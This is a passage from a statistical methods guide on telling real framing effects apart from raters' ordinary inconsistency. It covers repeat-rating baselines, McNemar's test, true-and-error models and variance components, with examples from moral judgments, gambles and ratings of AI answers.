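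But some opinions do seem to shift within two weeks. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analyzed 404 people who had chosen between pairs of hypothetical kidney patients in at least three sessions. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and found that two models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, which the researchers say could reflect either a more settled opinion or fatigue.

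Raters can also change because they are learning the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Each labeled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again. The total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average only 65% of the labels for a technique were kept. The annotators had become faster and more certain, and many had replaced broad labels with more specific ones. Language models also learned slightly more from the later labels. At least some of the changes were therefore probably improvements, but a calculation of w would count them all as noise.

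An interval of several days to two weeks between repeated ratings is a reasonable default. It gives raters time to forget their earlier answers without allowing months for their opinions to change. The four rounds of the recommended layout can take place a few days apart. Raters should also practice on other items first, so that most of their learning is over before the measurements begin.

### How inconsistent people are in practice

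The most detailed evidence on close calls comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). In its larger study, participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 pairs in each session were repeats, and each appeared twice per session with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled. The analysis included the 52 people who answered at least half of the questions.

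About 99% of a participant's answers matched that person's usual choice on three uncontroversial pairs, compared with 86–88% on three controversial pairs. Subtracting these figures from 1 would underestimate w, the chance that a person gives different answers when shown the same pair twice. If everyone matched their usual choice 86% of the time, two answers would differ on 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%, of repeats. Participants varied a lot, which lowers the estimate to about 20%. The same calculation gives 1–2% for the uncontroversial pairs.

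Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. On the controversial pairs, participants averaged 11 to 14 seconds on answers that departed from their usual choice and 9 to 10 seconds on the others. They had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so stray clicks were probably rare. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact about the patients. Participants were less consistent when their own weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores.

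The larger study by Keswani and colleagues found a similar pattern, with 6–20% of answers departing from a person's usual choice and more departures on harder pairs. These figures understate how inconsistent the participants were, because some saw each repeated pair only six times. Someone who answered six times by flipping a coin would still match their own more frequent choice 66% of the time on average.

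Judgments of AI answers may be even less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their choices after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The other 32% changed, including any that became ties. If the 75 choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that 32% would be about 23% to 43%, but they came from only ten people, so the true uncertainty is greater.

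Ordinary labeling tasks produce similar rates. In *Consistency is Key*, 16 people labeled 200 short texts, then relabeled them two weeks later. The four tasks included judging whether a text was offensive and whether one statement followed from another. The researchers chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed on, so the results probably overstate the inconsistency on typical texts. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) used a similar method with 22 people who labeled posts as hateful or not.

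| Judgment | Study | Interval | Answers that differed between two repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a kidney, uncontroversial pairs | Boerstler and colleagues | Up to two weeks | About 1–2% |
| Who gets a kidney, controversial pairs | Boerstler and colleagues | Up to two weeks | About 20% |
| Whether to sacrifice one person for five | Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | 6–8 days | 14% crossed the midpoint |
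| Which AI answer is better | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 3 days | 32% |
| Labels on disputed texts | Abercrombie and colleagues | 2 weeks | 26% |
| Whether a post is hateful, same language | Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran | 2–8 weeks | 28% |

### Matching the baseline to the framing test

None of these rates can simply be reused as the baseline for another study. Suppose a researcher rewords the controversial kidney pairs and finds that 22% of answers change. Nearly all of that change would look like framing if it were compared with the 1–2% from the uncontroversial pairs, but almost none would if it were compared with the 20% from the controversial pairs themselves. Using a baseline from uncontroversial items is an especially easy mistake to make in framing tests, because researchers tend to choose close calls, where rewording is most likely to change the answer.

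The baseline also depends on the rating task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) studied an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, then repeated the work twice, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The expert was much less consistent in choosing labels, where the index of inconsistency was between 0.71 and 0.83, than in deciding where segments began, where it was between 0.27 and 0.53. By contrast, in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale, and no rating moved by more than one point when they saw the pairs again after a delay.

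Raters also differ in how consistent they are. In the hate-speech study, one person gave the same label on only 20% of the repeated posts, while the most consistent rater did so on 92%. If the baseline came from careful volunteers, the extra noise from less careful paid raters would look like sensitivity to framing. AI judges need their own baselines for the same reason.

The hate-speech study also shows how a matched baseline can keep ordinary inconsistency from being mistaken for an effect of language. Its participants were native German speakers who were fluent in English. Each labeled 96 posts twice, at least two weeks apart, with half of the posts repeated in the same language and half in translation. People often judge moral questions differently in a second language, so the researchers expected more changes after translation. Participants changed 23% of their labels on the translated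 posts, but 28% on the posts repeated in the same language. The study therefore found no sign that translation added to ordinary inconsistency, although the researchers suspect that 96 posts were too few to isolate an effect of language.

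## Testing yes-or-no approvals

A rater's yes-or-no verdict can switch between frames from approval to rejection or from rejection to approval. The standard test compares how many raters switch in each direction. Estimating how many raters' verdicts depend on the frame also requires repeated answers.

Suppose that 500 raters judge one item once in frame A and once in frame B. Of these raters, 60% truly approve under both frames, 25% under neither, 12% only under A and 3% only under B, so 15% depend on the frame. Everyone also reports the opposite of their true opinion 10% of the time. On average, the answers would look like this:

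| | Approve under B | Reject under B |
|---|---|---|
| Approve under A | 251 | 87 |
| Reject under A | 51 | 111 |

### McNemar's test

The usual test for such a table goes back to McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*. It ignores the 362 raters who answered the same way both times. If the frame has no net effect, each of the 138 switchers is as likely to have gone one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two kinds of switch, divided by their total:

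χ² = (87 − 51)² / (87 + 51) = 9.4

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 5% of the time and a value of 9.4 or more about 0.2% of the time, so the result is clear evidence of a net shift toward approval under A.

The test has several versions, and the choice matters when few raters switch. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013) gives an example of 21 children examined before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven acquired overly sensitive airways and one lost the condition. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.034, but the exact version, which adds up coin-toss probabilities, gives 0.070. A compromise called the mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split, here 8/256, from the exact p-value, which leaves 0.039. The mid-p version is a good default. With a 5% threshold, it kept false alarms at or below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios that the paper examined.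 The exact version's false-alarm rate barely passed 3% even with 100 pairs, so it misses real shifts unnecessarily.

All these versions treat each pair of answers as independent, which fails when raters judge many items. Suppose that 20 raters judge 24 items each. One rater approves every item under A and rejects it under B, and the other 19 never switch. Counting the 24 switches separately gives a χ² of 24, which looks overwhelming, although only one person responded to the frame. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* faced the same problem when comparing patients' answers with their relatives', and used a correction by Durkalski and colleagues. For each rater, the analyst subtracts one kind of switch from the other and divides by the number of items. If d is the result, then

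χ² = (Σd)² / Σd²

In the example, d is 1 for one rater and 0 for the rest, so χ² is only 1.

The test measures only the net shift, and no correction can fix that. Suppose 15% of raters truly approve only under A, another 15% only under B, 45% under both and 25% under neither. Now 30% of raters are sensitive to the frame, twice as many as before. But about 93 of the 500 switch in each direction, so the expected difference is zero however many raters take part.

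Random errors also shrink any real net shift. In the original example, true approval is 72% under A and 63% under B, but observed approval is 67.6% and 60.4%, so the gap falls from 9 points to 7.2. With an error rate e in both frames, the true gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e, which is 0.8 here. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains the same effect in medical trials, where misclassifying patients at random makes a treatment look less effective.

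### Estimating how many raters depend on the frame

Exact repeats make it possible to count the raters whose changes cancel out. With a 10% error rate, the self-disagreement rate, w, is 18%. A rater with the same true opinion under both frames gives different answers if exactly one of them is an error, which also happens 18% of the time. A rater whose true opinion depends on the frame gives different answers unless exactly one is an error, which happens 82% of the time. If q is the share of frame-dependent raters, the cross-frame switch rate is

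c = (1 − q)w + q(1 − w)

Solving for q gives

q = (c − w) / (1 − 2w)

In the example, c is 0.85 × 0.18 + 0.15 × 0.82, or 27.6%. The formula then gives 0.096 / 0.64, which is the correct 15%.

The numerator, c − w, is the excess switching. At 9.6%, it understates the share of raters whose opinions depend on the frame. Only 85% of raters have stable opinions, so their errors produce 15.3 points of the switching, and subtracting w, which is 18 points, removes 2.7 too many. Errors also make another 2.7% of raters look consistent although their opinions depend on the frame. Adding both amounts back gives 15%. More than half of the raters who switch in this example have stable opinions, so switching alone doesn't reliably identify the people whom the wording affected.

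The net shift shows which framing gets more approvals from the frame-dependent raters. Dividing the observed 7.2 points by 0.8 gives a true net shift of 9 points. The shares who approve only under A and only under B add up to 15% and differ by 9 points, so they are 12% and 3% respectively.

The formula still works if raters have different error rates, provided that frame-dependent raters disagree with themselves as often, on average, as the rest. That condition may not hold, because people who are torn about an item could be both easier to sway and less consistent. If the frame-dependent raters in the example made errors 20% of the time instead of 10%, w would be 20.1%, c would be 25.5%, and the estimate of q would fall from 15% to 9%. If they made errors 5% of the time, the estimate would rise to 18%.

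A confidence interval for q has to allow for uncertainty in both c and w, which come from the same people. With two answers in each frame, every rater provides one exact repeat per frame and four cross-frame comparisons. The simplest way to get the interval is to bootstrap over raters. The analyst draws 500 raters at random, with replacement, from the original 500 and includes all of each rater's answers, along with any on other items. The analyst then calculates c, w and q for this new sample, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the q values.

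In the running example, the interval would typically be about 11% to 19% with 500 raters, and 5% to 25% with 100. Some resamples may give a negative q because c is lower than w. The analyst should keep these resamples, since an interval that extends below zero is a sign that noise alone could explain the switching.

### The true-and-error model

The calculation of q reduces the data to two rates. The true-and-error model uses each rater's full set of four answers, which also lets the analyst check the assumptions. Two answers under A and two under B can form 16 patterns. Behind them are four true patterns, with shares that add up to 1:

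- p₁₁ of raters truly approve under both frames
- p₁₀ approve only under A
- p₀₁ approve only under B
- p₀₀ approve under neither

Let e₁ be the error rate under A and e₂ the error rate under B. The probability that a rater approves twice under A and rejects twice under B is then

p₁₀(1 − e₁)²(1 − e₂)² + p₁₁(1 − e₁)²e₂² + p₀₀e₁²(1 − e₂)² + p₀₁e₁²e₂²

The first term covers raters who truly approve only under A and make no errors. The second covers those who truly approve under both frames but err both times under B, and so on. The other 15 patterns have similar formulas.

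In the running example, about 43 of the 500 raters (8.6%) would show this pattern. If nobody's opinion depended on the frame, only about four would, because each would have to make the same error twice. Raters who consistently approve under one frame and reject under the other are therefore much stronger evidence of framing than raters who switch once.

To fit the model, a computer searches for the shares and error rates that bring the predicted counts closest to the observed ones. The usual measure of the gap is

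χ² = Σ (observed − predicted)² / predicted

with the sum taken over the 16 patterns. The 16 counts must add up to the number of raters, so 15 of them are free to vary. The four shares use up three of these degrees of freedom and the two error rates use two more, leaving 10 to test the fit. A χ² above about 18.3 would mean that the model fits poorly at the 5% level.

The analyst then fits a restricted version with p₁₀ and p₀₁ set to zero, which attributes all switching between frames to error. If χ² rises by more than about 6, the restricted version fits significantly worse, which is evidence that some raters' opinions depend on the frame. Many of the 16 patterns are rare, and χ² tables are unreliable for small counts. *TEMAP2.R* (Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2018) provides a free program that finds the correct thresholds by simulation and bootstraps the estimates.

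They demonstrate the test on 107 people's choices between gambles. In one problem, the safer option was a 20% chance of $48 and the riskier was a 10% chance of $96, and both paid $4 otherwise. The other problem replaced the 80% chance of $4 that both options share with an 80% chance of $96. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, the shared part shouldn't matter, so people should choose the safer option in both problems or in neither. The prizes differ, so the problems are not a frame pair, but the test works the same way.

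| Answers across two rounds | People | Predicted if no one's true preference changes | Predicted if true preferences can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier in problem 1, safer in problem 2, both times | 43 | 21.0 | 40.9 |
| Safer in both problems, both times | 18 | 16.8 | 17.3 |
| Riskier in both problems, both times | 4 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Safer in problem 1, riskier in problem 2, both times | 2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
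| Safer in problem 2 both times, but different answers in problem 1 | 18 | 35.8 | 17.8 |
| All other patterns | 22 | 27.6 | 24.2 |

Without true changes, the model can account for the 43 people in the top row only through repeated errors. This requires error rates so high that the model predicts twice as many people contradicting themselves in problem 1 as actually did. Allowing true changes, with one error rate per problem, gives a χ² of 9.1, well within the range expected by chance, compared with 63.6 for the same model without true changes.

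Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca estimate that 65% of people truly preferred the riskier option in problem 1 and the safer one in problem 2, with a 95% interval from 53% to 76%, and that 3% had the opposite pattern. The shortcut formula gives a similar estimate, with q at 68%, because w averages 20% and c is 61% in these data.

### From betting experiments to repeated questions

The model began as an attempt to rule out carelessness as the cause of inconsistent answers. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked students to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each. One bet might offer a 99% chance of winning $4, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise. The first experiment involved 173 students and no real gambling. Students chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher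 in 42.5% of cases. They chose the riskier bet but priced the safer one higher in only 3.1%.

Lichtenstein and Slovic compared these results with a "null model" in which each student has one true preference but picks the wrong bet at one error rate and prices the wrong bet higher at another. If both error rates are below 50%, the bet that most students truly prefer should be chosen, and priced higher, more than half the time. Instead, most students' choices favored the safer bet in all three experiments (51%, 53% and 57%), while most of their prices favored the riskier one (88%, 61% and 70%). The 51% majority was very slim, however.

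The null model is hard to test in less extreme cases. Braga points out in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* that the model has three unknowns, while a table of four proportions contains only three independent numbers. Such a model can usually be made to fit even if it is false.

Later researchers reduced the number of unknowns by assuming equal error rates. Conlisk's *Three Variants on the Allais Example* (1989) tested students on problems like the pair of gambles above. According to Birnbaum's *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (2013), Conlisk's version of the model gave every question the same error rate, which justified the standard test of two proportions. If errors are equally common in both questions, they add the same number of switches in each direction, so any imbalance must come from true changes.

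Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti objected in 1993 that error rates might differ between questions, but their own model had more unknowns than their data could determine. From 2004 onward, Birnbaum developed a solution that asks each question twice. The repeats let researchers estimate each error rate separately and leave enough information to test the model.

### When one frame causes more errors

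Sopher and Gigliotti's objection matters a lot for framing tests, because one wording is often harder to understand than the other. In the earlier example, the confusing frame B raises the error rate from 5% to 20%. Suppose now that 80% of raters truly approve of the item under both frames and the other 20% under neither.

| | Frame A | Frame B |
|---|---|---|
| True approval | 80% | 80% |
| Error rate | 5% | 20% |
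| Observed approval | 77% | 68% |
| Self-disagreement rate | 9.5% | 32% |

Observed approval falls by nine points from frame A to frame B. In single comparisons, 16% of raters approve under A and reject under B, while 7% do the reverse. With 500 raters, that is 80 against 35, and McNemar's test gives a χ² of 17.6, which would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 trials. Frame B only makes raters misreport, but because there are more approvers than rejecters, more of the errors turn approvals into rejections, and the result looks like strong evidence that B puts people off.

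Exact repeats of both frames reveal the problem, as before, and they also provide the correction. If w₁ and w₂ are the self-disagreement rates under A and B, the rate of cross-frame switching from noise alone is

v = [1 − √((1 − 2w₁)(1 − 2w₂))] / 2

The analyst then uses v in place of w in the formula for q. Here v is 23%, which equals the observed switch rate, so q is zero. Using the simple average of w₁ and w₂, 20.75%, would give an apparent q of about 4%. The average is a good approximation when the two rates are similar, but v is better when they are far apart.

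The wording caused the nine-point fall, and anyone who trains a reward model on verdicts from frame B will get noisier labels. But the raters' opinions didn't change, and a clearer sentence should fix the problem.

Error rates may also depend on a rater's true opinion. Suppose that 55% of raters truly approve of an item under both frames and that frame A causes no errors. Under frame B, a leading phrase makes 20% of the approvers answer "no" and 5% of the rejecters answer "yes". Observed approval falls from 55% to 46%, turning a majority for the item into a majority against it. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca therefore warn that errors alone could produce even opposite majorities, which many researchers take as proof of a true change.

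The most general model gives each frame two error rates, one for raters who truly approve and one for those who truly reject. Even with these four error rates, the assumption that true preferences stay the same across frames still fails in the gambling data, where χ² is 49.0 with the assumption and 8.7 without it. But the estimated share of people whose true preference changed drops from 68% to 51%, because the larger model attributes more of the switching to error.

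We can't tell from the data which of these figures is better. Lee (2018), in *Bayesian methods for analyzing true-and-error models*, compared the models by how well each predicts the data before any fitting, which penalizes unnecessary flexibility. The data supported the model with a single error rate only 1.45 times as strongly as the model with four, a difference Lee considers barely worth mentioning. Birnbaum (2019), in *Bayesian and frequentist analysis of True and Error models*, disputes some of Lee's points about how to penalize complexity but agrees that the two analyses reached very similar conclusions. A framing study of this size could therefore show convincingly that some raters depend on the frame while leaving their share uncertain by 17 points or more. It should report q under each plausible assumption about errors.

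### Whether answers or only errors are independent

The model's explanation of why people contradict themselves is also disputed. Birnbaum has argued about it with the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and his colleagues. They first argued over whether people's choices are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

Regenwetter's group assumes that a person has several rankings in mind and draws one at random for each choice, so each answer is independent of the last. Under this assumption, someone who picks X over Y 60% of the time has no single true preference. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) argues instead that a person holds one set of preferences throughout a session, and that only the errors are independent.

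In a hypothetical example from Birnbaum, someone answers the same question twice in each of 20 sessions, choosing X both times in the first eight sessions and Y both times in the other 12. Overall, they choose Y 60% of the time. If the answers were independent, the two in a session would differ 48% of the time. They never differ, but the 60% figure alone can't show that.

Birnbaum describes similar cases in experiments with 136 participants, 18 of whom reversed all 20 of their choices from one block of questions to another at least once. If the answers were independent, the chance of this in any one comparison of two blocks would be less than one in a million. A much more plausible explanation is that these people changed their approach to the whole set of questions.

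Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, defended the independence assumption with data from 18 people who each made 800 choices in one session. For each person and pair of gambles, they tested whether consecutive answers to the same question differed as often as chance would predict. About 3% of the 540 tests rejected independence, no more than would be expected from false alarms alone. They also argued that Birnbaum's own tests had unknown false-alarm rates, and that his findings did not recur in the two-thirds of the data he had left out. Birnbaum replied that all three parts of the data show significant violations and that his tests are, if anything, too cautious.

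The evidence favors Birnbaum on the main point. Each of the 540 tests used only 20 answers to a single question, so they could easily have missed modest dependence, or changes that affected many questions at once. Their results also don't account for the people who reversed 20 choices together. But Birnbaum's model has weaknesses. In Braga's review of experiments on choice, models with one constant error rate for everyone did poorly on their own, and the best models combined occasional errors with preferences that vary from one choice to the next.

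Fortunately, excess switching has a meaning under both views. Suppose that a rater approves with probability θ₁ under A and θ₂ under B, and that chance affects each answer separately. Then

c − w = (θ₁ − θ₂)²

where w is the average of the rater's self-disagreement rates under the two frames. Across many raters, excess switching is the average of these squared changes. In the running example, 15% of raters go from a 90% chance of approving to 10% or the reverse, and 0.15 × 0.8² gives the familiar 9.6%. But the same figure could come from 38% of raters whose chance of approving changes by 50 points. Excess switching above zero is therefore evidence that the frame matters to someone, whereas q counts the people affected only if opinions change completely or not at all.

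Under the confusing frame, approvers' chance of approving falls from 95% to 80% and rejecters' rises from 5% to 20%, so excess switching is 2.25% even though q is zero. This would count as a change in what people tend to choose under Regenwetter's approach, and as a change in how often they err under Birnbaum's. The direction of the changes is more informative than the label, because confusion moves both groups toward 50% while persuasion moves them both in the same direction.

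The true-and-error model also fails if errors aren't independent, for example because a distracted rater gets several answers wrong in a row. One simple check is to apply McNemar's test to the exact repeats. If 25% of raters go from approval to rejection between two showings of the same wording and only 5% go the other way, something other than random error is causing the difference. Raters may have become stricter or learned more about the task. A poor fit across the 16 patterns is a more general sign that the model's assumptions don't hold.

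### Opinions that drift between sessions

When raters return on different days, some of them will have changed their minds. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) extends the true-and-error model to allow for this with a Markov process, in which a person's next true pattern depends only on the current one. A rater who approves under both frames this week might have a 90% chance of doing so next week and a 10% chance of approving only under frame A. Random errors then affect the answers in each session. Because most opinions persist from one session to the next, the model predicts that answers will differ more between sessions further apart, as they did in Birnbaum's earlier experiments.

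To separate drift from error, each session has to include every frame at least twice. Disagreements within a session then measure error alone, and disagreements between sessions measure error plus drift. Following one person this way takes many sessions. In *The individual true and error model*, Schramm (2020) looks for ways to get more out of limited data when estimating how much of the time a person truly holds a given set of preferences.

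A four-round layout with several days between rounds cannot make this separation, but it can still give a good estimate of q. If 10% of raters reverse their true opinions between any two rounds, regardless of frame, w rises from 18% to 24.4% and c from 27.6% to 32.1%, but the formula still gives a q of 15%. Drift affects the full model more, because the model treats it as independent error. A rater who comes to approve of an item before the third round will probably approve of it in the fourth round too, so these supposed errors occur together and the model fits less well.

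## Splitting the variance of graded ratings

Most ratings on a 100-point slider change at least a little when a rater sees an item again, so counting changed answers is of little use. The analyst instead uses generalizability theory to divide the variance in the ratings among its sources.

Older test theory treated a score as a true value plus a single error term. Brennan (2004), in *Some Perspectives on Inconsistencies Among Measurement Models*, traces the idea of separating error by source to Ronald Fisher, who showed in 1925 how an experiment that varies several conditions can measure how much variation each one causes. Lee Cronbach applied this idea to psychological tests. In 1957 he planned to spend a few weeks on reliability for a measurement handbook, but he and his colleagues never moved on to the other topics. They published their findings in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*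 (Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues, 1972).

### What each component means

The basic model described a rating as the overall average plus leniency, merit, a frame effect, interactions and noise. Generalizability theory splits the interactions into four terms:

I(r,i,f) = RI(r,i) + RF(r,f) + IF(i,f) + RIF(r,i,f)

RI is one rater's fondness for one item, which cancels in a frame pair. The other three terms describe how the frame's effect varies between raters and items. A variance component is the variance of a single term, and if the terms are independent, the components add up to the variance of a single rating.

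With only two frames, it is easier to work with gaps. A gap is a rater's average rating of an item in frame A minus the same rater's average for it in frame B. Suppose that 50 raters judge 20 items on a 100-point slider, twice in each frame, which gives 1,000 gaps. They might break down like this:

| Component | Plain meaning | Contribution to the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Everyone shifts | Moves the average gap to 3 points |
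| Rater-by-frame | Some people shift more than others on all items | Variance of 25 |
| Item-by-frame | Some items shift more than others for all raters | Variance of 16 |
| Rater-by-item-by-frame (the three-way term) | Particular people shift on particular items | Variance of 40 |
| Residual noise | Ratings change even without rewording | Variance of 144 |

The average shift of 3 points is a poor guide to individual raters. The rater-by-frame variance of 25 corresponds to a standard deviation (SD) of 5 points. If raters' shifts follow a bell curve, about 27% of raters actually give higher average ratings in frame B over many items.

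### Correcting frame differences for noise

The variances in the table add up to 225, so the observed gaps have an SD of 15 points. Much of that is noise. Let s be the SD of the noise in one rating, which is the standard error of measurement from the section on self-disagreement, and let R be the number of ratings per frame. Averaging R ratings reduces the noise variance to s²/R. A gap is the difference between two of these averages, and the variances of independent errors add, so

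variance of observed gaps = variance of true gaps + 2s²/R

Here s is 12 and R is 2, so the noise contributes 2 × 144 / 2, or 144. Subtracting this from 225 leaves 81, and the true gaps therefore have an SD of 9 points. Noise accounts for 144/225, or 64%, of the apparent variance.

The same raters would seem more sensitive to framing in a study with fewer repeats. With one rating per frame, the observed SD would be about 19 points, and noise would make up 78% of the variance. With eight ratings per frame, the SD would be about 11 points and the noise share 31%. Studies with different numbers of repeats are therefore comparable only after this correction. If one frame is noisier than the other, the sum of the two noise variances replaces 2s².

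### Why the three-way term requires exact repeats

If the 50 raters had judged each item only once in each frame, the noise variance in the gaps would be 288, and the three-way term would add 40. Without exact repeats, an analyst would see only the total of 328, which could also come from noise with an SD of 12.8 points and no three-way effect, or from three-way effects alone.

More raters or items won't help. *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects* (Brennan, 2017) discusses a similar "problem of one", in which a study includes only one condition of some kind, such as a single essay topic. Some effects then can't be separated, even by repeating the study with the same flaw. But a small additional study with more than one condition can help. Similarly, a framing study could collect exact repeats for only some of its raters and items, as long as their noise is typical of the rest.

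Many studies do not separate raters' own inconsistency from their disagreements over particular cases. In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, reviewers read case notes and judged how preventable each death was. Residual variance, which combined both sources, made up between 58% and 71% of the variance in a single review. The remedy depends on which source is larger, because having the same reviewer read a case again would average out inconsistency but not disagreement, which would require additional reviewers.

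*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) could separate persistent disagreement over particular essays from noise between repeats because 12 AI models scored each of 977 Portuguese essays three times. The disagreement accounted for 14.3% of the variance and the noise for 7.8%. If each model had scored each essay only once, the two would have appeared as a single residual of about 22%. Depending on the model, 38–100% of the noise came from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words.

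Repeating an identical prompt isn't enough on its own, because a judge with no random noise can still change its ratings when the wording changes. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) therefore recommends scoring the same responses under several phrasings of the instructions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* similarly notes that a reliability analysis may miss a judge's consistent bias toward answers in a particular position.

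### Estimating the components

With complete data, the calculation needs only averages and squares. The first step is to estimate the noise variance, s², as half the average squared difference between exact repeats. In the example, the average squared difference is 288, so s² is 144.

The analyst then puts the gaps in a table with 50 rows for the raters and 20 columns for the items, and calculates three mean squares:

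- The rater mean square is 20 times the variance of the row averages.
- The item mean square is 50 times the variance of the column averages.
- The leftover mean square measures the variation that remains after removing the row and column averages. It is the sum of the squared leftovers divided by 49 × 19.

On average, these quantities have the following values:

leftover mean square = three-way component + 2s²/R

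rater mean square = leftover mean square + 20 × rater-by-frame component

item mean square = leftover mean square + 50 × item-by-frame component

If the mean squares are 684 for raters, 984 for items and 184 for the residual, the rater-by-frame component is (684 − 184)/20 = 25, the item-by-frame component is (984 − 184)/50 = 16, and the three-way component is 184 − 144 = 40. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) gives the general formulas for three crossed factors, using a writing test as the example.

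If some ratings are missing, a mixed-effects model is more convenient. It combines fixed averages, such as the difference between two frames, with random terms for raters, items and their interactions. The usual fitting method is restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the variances that best explain the data after allowing for the fixed averages. In lme4, a free package for the statistical software R, the model is

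rating ~ frame + (1|rater) + (1|item) + (1|rater:item) + (1|rater:frame) + (1|item:frame) + (1|rater:item:frame)

Each term in parentheses adds one variance component, and the program adds the residual noise automatically. The frame components in its output refer to ratings, not gaps, so they are 12.5, 8 and 20, half the values above. REML and mean squares usually agree. They gave nearly the same components in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, where participants rated pictures twice.

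Raters may also become stricter or more generous as a group between rounds, which would inflate the noise estimate. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* accounts for this with a term for whether a person is seeing an image for the first or second time. A framing study can add a similar term for the round.

#### Negative estimates

Subtraction sometimes produces a negative variance estimate. If the leftover mean square were 130, the estimated three-way component would be 130 − 144, or −14. This happens often when the true component is close to zero, and REML programs typically report zero instead. An analyst can also report zero for a single study, but should keep negative values when averaging estimates from several studies, because changing them to zero would make the average too high.

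A strongly negative estimate suggests a flaw in the design. For example, the exact repeats may have been further apart in time than the differently framed versions, giving opinions more time to drift.

#### Intervals and tests

The uncertainty around a variance estimate extends further above the estimate than below it. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* quotes the statistician Douglas Bates, who called an approximate standard error "woefully inadequate" for describing the precision of such estimates. In the example, the 95% interval for the rater-by-frame component of 25 runs from about 15 to 44. The interval for the item-by-frame component of 16 runs from about 8 to 38, and is relatively wider because there are only 20 items. These intervals assume that the effects are normally distributed. For more complicated data, the analyst can simulate new datasets from the fitted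 model, refit the model to each one, and base the interval on the spread of the resulting estimates.

To test whether a variance component is zero, the analyst fits the model with and without it and doubles the difference in log-likelihood, a measure of fit. In large samples, the correct 5% cutoff is about 2.71, not the 3.84 normally used when adding one quantity to a model. The cutoff is lower because a variance can't be negative. If the true value is zero, the best estimate will be exactly zero in about half of all samples, and in those samples the extra term won't improve the fit. Using the lower cutoff amounts to halving the usual p-value, and using 3.84 would miss some real effects. In small samples, it is safer to find the cutoff by simulating data without the component.

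With complete data, a ratio of mean squares serves the same purpose. The leftover mean square of 184 is 1.28 times the noise of 144. With 1,000 gaps, chance alone would produce a ratio that large less than once in 10,000 studies, so some raters are responding to the wording of particular items.

### When the rating scale distorts the components

On a five-point scale, the step from 1 to 2 may represent a bigger change of opinion than the step from 3 to 4. An ordinal mixed model allows for this by treating each rater's opinion as a point on a continuous scale and estimating the cutoffs between the five answers. The continuous scale has no natural unit, so the software usually fixes the noise variance (at 1 or about 3.29, depending on the model) and measures everything else relative to it. If one frame makes raters less consistent, the extra noise can look like weaker opinions in a standard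 model, so the analyst should allow the noise to differ between frames.

The choice of scale can affect some variance components more than others. In the British part of the hospital study, differences between cases accounted for 27% of the variance both on an ordinal scale, analyzed in this way, and on a percentage scale. Differences between reviewers accounted for 14% on the ordinal scale and 9% on the percentage scale, although the intervals were wide enough that this gap could be due to chance.

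Ratings clustered at the ends of a scale can also produce a misleading item-by-frame component. Suppose a frame improves everyone's opinion of every item by 10 points. An item rated 50 rises to 60, but one rated 97 can rise only to 100. The analysis will show an item-by-frame component even though opinions of both items improved equally. Noise also shrinks near the ends of the scale, so subtracting the average noise removes too much there. Choosing items with ratings near the middle helps, as does using a model that treats a rating of 100 as "100 or more". If an item-by-frame component disappears when the analyst leaves out the items near the ends, it probably came from the scale's limits.

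Raters also use scales differently. According to *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, differences between raters' averages may reflect how they use the scale rather than what they think. The rater-by-frame component may also partly reflect scale use. If one rater spreads ratings over the whole slider and another uses only the middle half, the same change of opinion will move the first rater's answers twice as far as the second's.

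Finally, some raters are noisier than others. Suppose half the raters have a noise SD of 4 points and the other half 16.5. Their average noise variance is still 144, so the correction for the whole group is right. (Averaging the SDs first and then squaring would give only 105.) But the average is misleading for individuals. With two ratings per frame, a 15-point gap between frames is nearly four times the typical noise for a steady rater and less than the typical noise for an erratic one. A model that estimates noise separately for each rater avoids this error, though it needs more repeat ratings.

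### Testing one wording or wording in general

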